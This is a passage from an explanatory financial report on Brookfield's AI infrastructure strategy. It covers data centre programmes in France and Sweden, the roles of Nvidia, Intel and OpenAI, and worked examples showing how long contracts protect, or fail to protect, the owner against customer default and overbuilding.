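No contract can keep data centres from competing with households for fuel. An efficient 2 GW gas plant running 90% of the time burns about 0.3 billion cubic feet a day, which hardly matters in a country that produces more than 100 billion. Filling Rashid's whole 70 GW gap with plants like this would take nearly 10 billion. Unless producers raised output to match, gas would become more expensive, and so would heating and electricity, even for people who live nowhere near a data centre.

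## Data centres, chips and the contracts meant to guard against overbuilding

Once a site has electricity, Brookfield needs a customer who will pay enough, for long enough, to cover its cost. Brookfield's executives say they sign that customer before they build. How much the contract protects Brookfield depends on what it is building, because a data centre can last for decades, while the chips inside may be outdated in five years.

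### Data centres and national programmes

Rashid told analysts in August 2026 that Brookfield has six data centre companies on five continents, according to Brookfield Asset Management's transcript. Besides Compass, Data4 and DCI, the firm has held stakes in Centersquare in North America, Ascenty in Latin America and Digital Connexion in India. These companies lease data centres to large customers and sometimes sell the buildings once the rent is coming in. At the September 2025 investor day, Peer Marshall gave the example of a portfolio of "stabilized" Data4 buildings, Brookfield Asset Management reported. Such a sale returns money to clients early, and the buyer takes on the risk that the tenant leaves when the lease ends.

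Brookfield has also announced investment programmes in countries that want AI computing within their borders. The largest is in France, where the firm promised €20 billion by 2030. Connect CRE's *Brookfield Asset Management Signals Additional Large Data Centre Investments* reports that €15 billion was for data centres through Data4 and €5 billion for supporting infrastructure. By August 2026 the total had grown to €30 billion.

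The French programme began with an industrial site in northern France that Brookfield's property business already owned. Rashid said in September 2025 that the site had hundreds of acres and 100 megawatts of power. His colleagues worked out how to increase the power about tenfold, and Brookfield then approached the French government and the European Union about the site.

In Sweden, Brookfield committed up to SEK 95 billion ($9.8 billion) over 10 to 15 years, according to RCR Wireless' *Brookfield launches strategy to build AI infra at scale*. Most of it is for a site in Strängnäs, where the planned capacity rose from 300 to 750 megawatts. The full commitment comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt, a small fraction of what a gigawatt would cost in Kentucky, so the Swedish budget probably doesn't include chips, which someone else would have to buy.

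Rashid told Walker (2026), in *Brookfield’s vision for the ‘backbone of AI’*, that European governments should speed up permits and offer "some sort of contingent financial support" to make projects cheaper to finance. A loan guarantee, for example, would help Brookfield build but leave taxpayers with part of the loss if the customers didn't come.

### Radiant, Nvidia and the $500 billion plan

Brookfield launched a cloud company called Radiant alongside BAIIF in November 2025. Radiant is to build AI factories to Nvidia's designs and support Brookfield's national programmes, according to RENX's *Brookfield unveils US$100B AI infra investment strategy*. A landlord like Data4 normally provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. A cloud company like Radiant also rents out the chips, so it bears the risk that they lose value quickly.

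Flatt and Teskey wrote in their August 2025 letter, which RCR Wireless quoted, that renting chips under long-term contracts would ease "the burden on corporate balance sheets", because the customer avoids a huge purchase up front. Brookfield's investors and lenders take on that burden instead.

Nvidia sells the chips, designs the data centres that house them and has invested in BAIIF. It is also working with Brookfield and Naver, the South Korean internet company, to expand the country's AI infrastructure. Teskey said in August that Nvidia was a cornerstone investor and the technology partner in the compute platform (presumably Radiant) at the centre of that expansion.

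Nvidia's investment is therefore weak evidence that BAIIF will do well for everyone else. If $30 billion of the $100 billion programme went on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would make more than $20 billion after production costs, based on its recent margin of over 70%. It could lose its entire stake in the fund and still make a large profit overall, whereas Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, another investor, has no chip sales to offset a loss.

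In August 2026, Nvidia set out a plan with six financial firms, including Brookfield, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If the six raised equal amounts, Brookfield's share would be over $83 billion, nearly as much as the whole BAIIF programme. The plan should help customers who can't easily finance their own chips, who are also the most likely to stop paying.

### Intel and OpenAI

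Brookfield's partnership with Intel predates its AI strategy. In 2022 the two agreed to invest up to $30 billion in chip factories in Arizona, with Intel owning 51% and Brookfield 49%. Intel runs the factories and has the right to buy everything they make. According to Intel's annual reports, it also faces penalties if production falls below agreed minimums. This arrangement is a little like a take-or-pay contract, because Intel bears much of the cost of weak demand.

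Teskey said in August that Brookfield had partnered with OpenAI to launch a company that helps businesses adopt AI, including Brookfield's own industrial and manufacturing companies. Wider adoption would support demand for data centres, though one venture won't make much difference to a $10 trillion forecast. Brookfield could also learn early on from the venture whether ordinary companies find AI worth paying for.

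### The protection Teskey describes

On the August call, Crispin Love of Piper Sandler asked what would protect Brookfield if the industry did overbuild. "We don't build on spec," Teskey replied, according to Brookfield Asset Management. He said the firm builds only once it has secured long-term revenue from a customer with strong credit. The first contract has to repay all the capital and provide a return on it, so Brookfield doesn't depend on finding another customer or selling the asset at a good price.

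Rashid was more cautious on the same call, saying "we seek" such a return over the contract term. Neither said how large the return would be. A $100 million building with a 20-year lease must earn about $8 million a year after running costs to repay the investment with a 5% return, or about $11.7 million with a 10% return. Peer Marshall said the flagship infrastructure fund consistently earns returns in the mid-teens. If the first lease provides only a modest return, Brookfield may need borrowing, a sale or a second lease to reach the mid-teens.

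The rule can't cover every dollar either. Brookfield says waits for power can be as long as six years, so a developer often has to secure land and apply for electricity before it knows who the tenant will be. "No building on spec" presumably means no major construction, and any money Brookfield spends before construction starts is still at risk. Kentucky will be a good test, since the partners announced the campus without naming a tenant.

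Signing a customer doesn't guarantee that the site will be ready on time. Rashid told Walker that newcomers may agree to unrealistic construction schedules and that there would be "a few casualties along the way". Brookfield has more experience than most, but it faces the same shortages of equipment and power.

### What happens if the customer fails

Rashid said in September 2025 that Brookfield's data centre and renewable power contracts run for 20 years or more. Contracts for chips are much shorter, typically four or five years for a large customer. CoreWeave, one of the biggest companies that rent out Nvidia chips, reported an average contract length of about four years when it went public in 2025. Chip contracts are usually take-or-pay, so the customer must pay even if it doesn't use the chips.

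Suppose Brookfield buys $100 million of chips and rents them to one customer for five years. The customer pays at the end of each year, Brookfield wants a 10% return, and the chips have no resale value. The yearly payment *P*, after running costs, has to satisfy:

100 = *P* × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) ≈ *P* × 3.79

So *P* is about $26.4 million. If the customer makes all five payments, changes in the price of computing don't matter to Brookfield.

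Suppose the customer fails after the third payment and Brookfield rents the chips to someone else at half the price. The table compares this with a building that costs the same and has a 20-year lease. Present value is what the payments are worth at the start, discounted at 10% a year.

| | Chips, 5 years | Building, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment needed | $26.4m | $11.7m |
| Present value of the first three payments | $65.6m | $29.2m |
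| Present value with the rest at half price | $82.8m | $64.6m |

The owner of the chips collects about $105.5 million in cash on its $100 million investment, a return of only about 2% a year. If nobody rents the chips again, it recovers $79 million.

Half price isn't an extreme assumption, since rents for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. The shortage of computing power in 2026 would make a similar fall less likely for now.

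The building does worse in the example because when the tenant fails, it still owes 17 years of rent. A longer lease gives the owner more protection from falling prices, but the owner also has to rely on the same tenant for more years. In practice, a building with a grid connection should hold its value much better than five-year-old chips, so the owner might not have to halve the rent.

In both cases, the contract moves the risk from future prices to the customer's solvency. The two are related, because a company that sells AI services is most likely to fail when there is too much computing capacity, which is also when its landlord will struggle to find a replacement.

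Debt makes the failure more damaging. If lenders put up $70 million of the $100 million at 7% interest, repaid in equal instalments over five years, the loan payments are about $17.1 million a year. While the customer pays, the owners keep $9.3 million a year on their $30 million, a return of about 17%. After the failure, the new rent of $13.2 million doesn't cover those payments. The owners end up with about $28 million, less than they put in, and the lenders are nearly $8 million short.

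Most such losses would fall on clients, including those whose money BAM lends, and on the rest of the Brookfield group. Between BAM's separate listing in 2022 and May 2025, the group committed $16 billion to its own funds, of which BAM committed only $1.3 billion, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q1 2025 Conference Call/Webcast Transcript* (2025).

The safest customers have the least reason to rent. A company that can borrow at 5% could finance the same chips itself for $23.1 million a year, while renting them from Brookfield would cost $26.4 million, or 14% more.

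Rashid's answer seems to be cheaper financing. In September 2025 he discussed chip rental in Infrastructure Investor's *Brookfield* (2025), a podcast billed as covering how to finance compute at an infrastructure cost of capital. Cheaper financing would narrow the gap, but investors would then accept a lower return on equipment that ages quickly. Strong companies sometimes pay extra to get capacity sooner. Microsoft, for example, signed rental deals worth tens of billions of dollars with smaller cloud companies in 2025.

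### From "low risk" to "reasonable" questions

In 2025 Brookfield mostly argued that there wouldn't be a glut. Its white paper found a "low risk of overbuilding", according to RCR Wireless' *Brookfield forecasts $7 trillion AI infra boom*, and Brookfield used almost the same words on its website for individual investors. Teskey called the idea that DeepSeek would reduce the need for data centres "headline noise" in Brookfield Asset Management's *Bernstein 41st Annual Strategic Decisions Conference Presentation with Connor Teskey* (2025).

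Rashid was already more careful at the September 2025 investor day, where he said Brookfield and its investors were "rightly thinking about" whether AI was a bubble. He recalled the British railway boom of the 1840s and the fibre-optic boom of 1995 to 2001, both of which ended in bankruptcies. According to Brookfield Asset Management, he then gave reasons for confidence: Brookfield had long contracts with strong customers, technology companies were reporting good early results from AI, and data centres were scarce, with less than 2.5% of American capacity vacant.

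The vacancy figure doesn't rule out overbuilding, because it measures how much space tenants have leased, and tenants can lease more than they turn out to need. The Real Deal's *Despite bubble fears, Brookfield tees up $10B AI infrastructure fund* (2025), which covered BAIIF's launch, described Brookfield as betting that AI was an arms race and not a bubble. It could easily be both, since companies in an arms race build partly because they are afraid of falling behind.

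Rashid also said that fibre is different because it has "unlimited capacity". He has a point, because better equipment at each end let telecom companies send far more data through cables they had already laid. But new chips also do more work with the same electricity, so a data centre can produce more computing after upgrading its chips. Whether that creates a glut depends on how fast demand grows, which is the subject of the Jevons argument.

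In spring 2026 Rashid told Walker that Brookfield's view on a possible bubble had "not changed at all in the last 24 months". But on the August call he described questions about overbuilding as "reasonable", said it was "inevitable for some capital to be poorly allocated", and added that Brookfield's approach "does not require us to forecast the AI market perfectly". Brookfield still expects strong demand, but its argument now relies more on contracts meant to protect it if demand disappoints.

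### How strong are the objections?

Other developers also say they sign customers before they build. In Bisnow's *Data Center Real Estate Leaders Dismiss Growing AI Bubble Warnings*, industry leaders contrast the AI boom with the dot-com era, when companies built for customers they expected to appear. The distinction is fair, but the customers are also guessing at demand, and if they all overestimate it, the industry can overbuild even with every building leased.

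The biggest worry is that there are so few of these customers. An office building can have tenants from many industries, but AI is a niche that has yet to find a profitable business model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Connect CRE. Rashid's own evidence illustrates the problem. In September 2025 he pointed to Oracle's results from the night before, which showed its contracted future revenue had jumped to $455 billion. The Journal then reported that most of the new revenue would come from OpenAI, so a landlord with Oracle as its tenant may be relying on OpenAI.

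Teskey replies that Brookfield can pick the best projects and "the best credit counterparties". This is convincing for Microsoft or Google, which could pay their rent from other businesses even if AI disappointed, but less so for a $100 billion programme that also has to find customers for chips. Many of BAIIF's investors will also own shares in the same technology companies. The journal of PREA, an association of institutional property investors, says data centres combine property and infrastructure risk with "equity-market concentration risk".

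Nvidia's role as both seller and investor resembles that of Lucent, an equipment maker that committed around $8 billion to financing its customers during the telecom boom. Many of them failed, and Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales. Rashid presents the relationship with Nvidia as an advantage for Brookfield because chips are scarce. That is probably right for now, since Nvidia has little need to finance weak buyers while it can sell every chip it makes. The danger would grow if sales slowed and Nvidia started using its own money to keep them up.

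Because chips become obsolete quickly, Brookfield aims to recover their cost within the first contract, which works as long as the customer stays in business. The buildings can become outdated too, because newer racks of chips draw far more power and may require expensive new cooling and wiring long before a 20-year lease ends. The lease has to make clear who pays for these upgrades.

Competition from rival funds could also push Brookfield into accepting worse terms. In a CBRE survey cited by Connect CRE, 95% of 92 major investors planned to put more money into data centres. Rashid said in August that BAIIF also invests in on-site power and compute, where there is less competition and he expects better returns. But Brookfield would then be avoiding competition partly by buying chips, which lose value faster than data centres, and the higher returns may simply compensate for that risk.

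Brookfield's leaders don't quite agree about credit. Teskey said in August that lenders could "absolutely" support the build-out, but a few months earlier Rashid had told Walker that capital could run short within 12 to 18 months. Rashid expected the cost of capital to adjust. If investors wanted 12% instead of 10%, the yearly payment on the $100 million building would rise from $11.7 million to $13.4 million. A developer that had already agreed the rent on a long lease but not its financing would have to absorb the difference.

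When a few large borrowers ran into trouble in late 2025, Peer Marshall called the events "very isolated", according to Brookfield Asset Management (BAM). She added that a wider downturn would suit Brookfield's opportunistic credit funds, which look for bargains when other lenders pull back. That would be some comfort to BAM's shareholders, but not much to clients who had already invested in data centres at pre-downturn prices.
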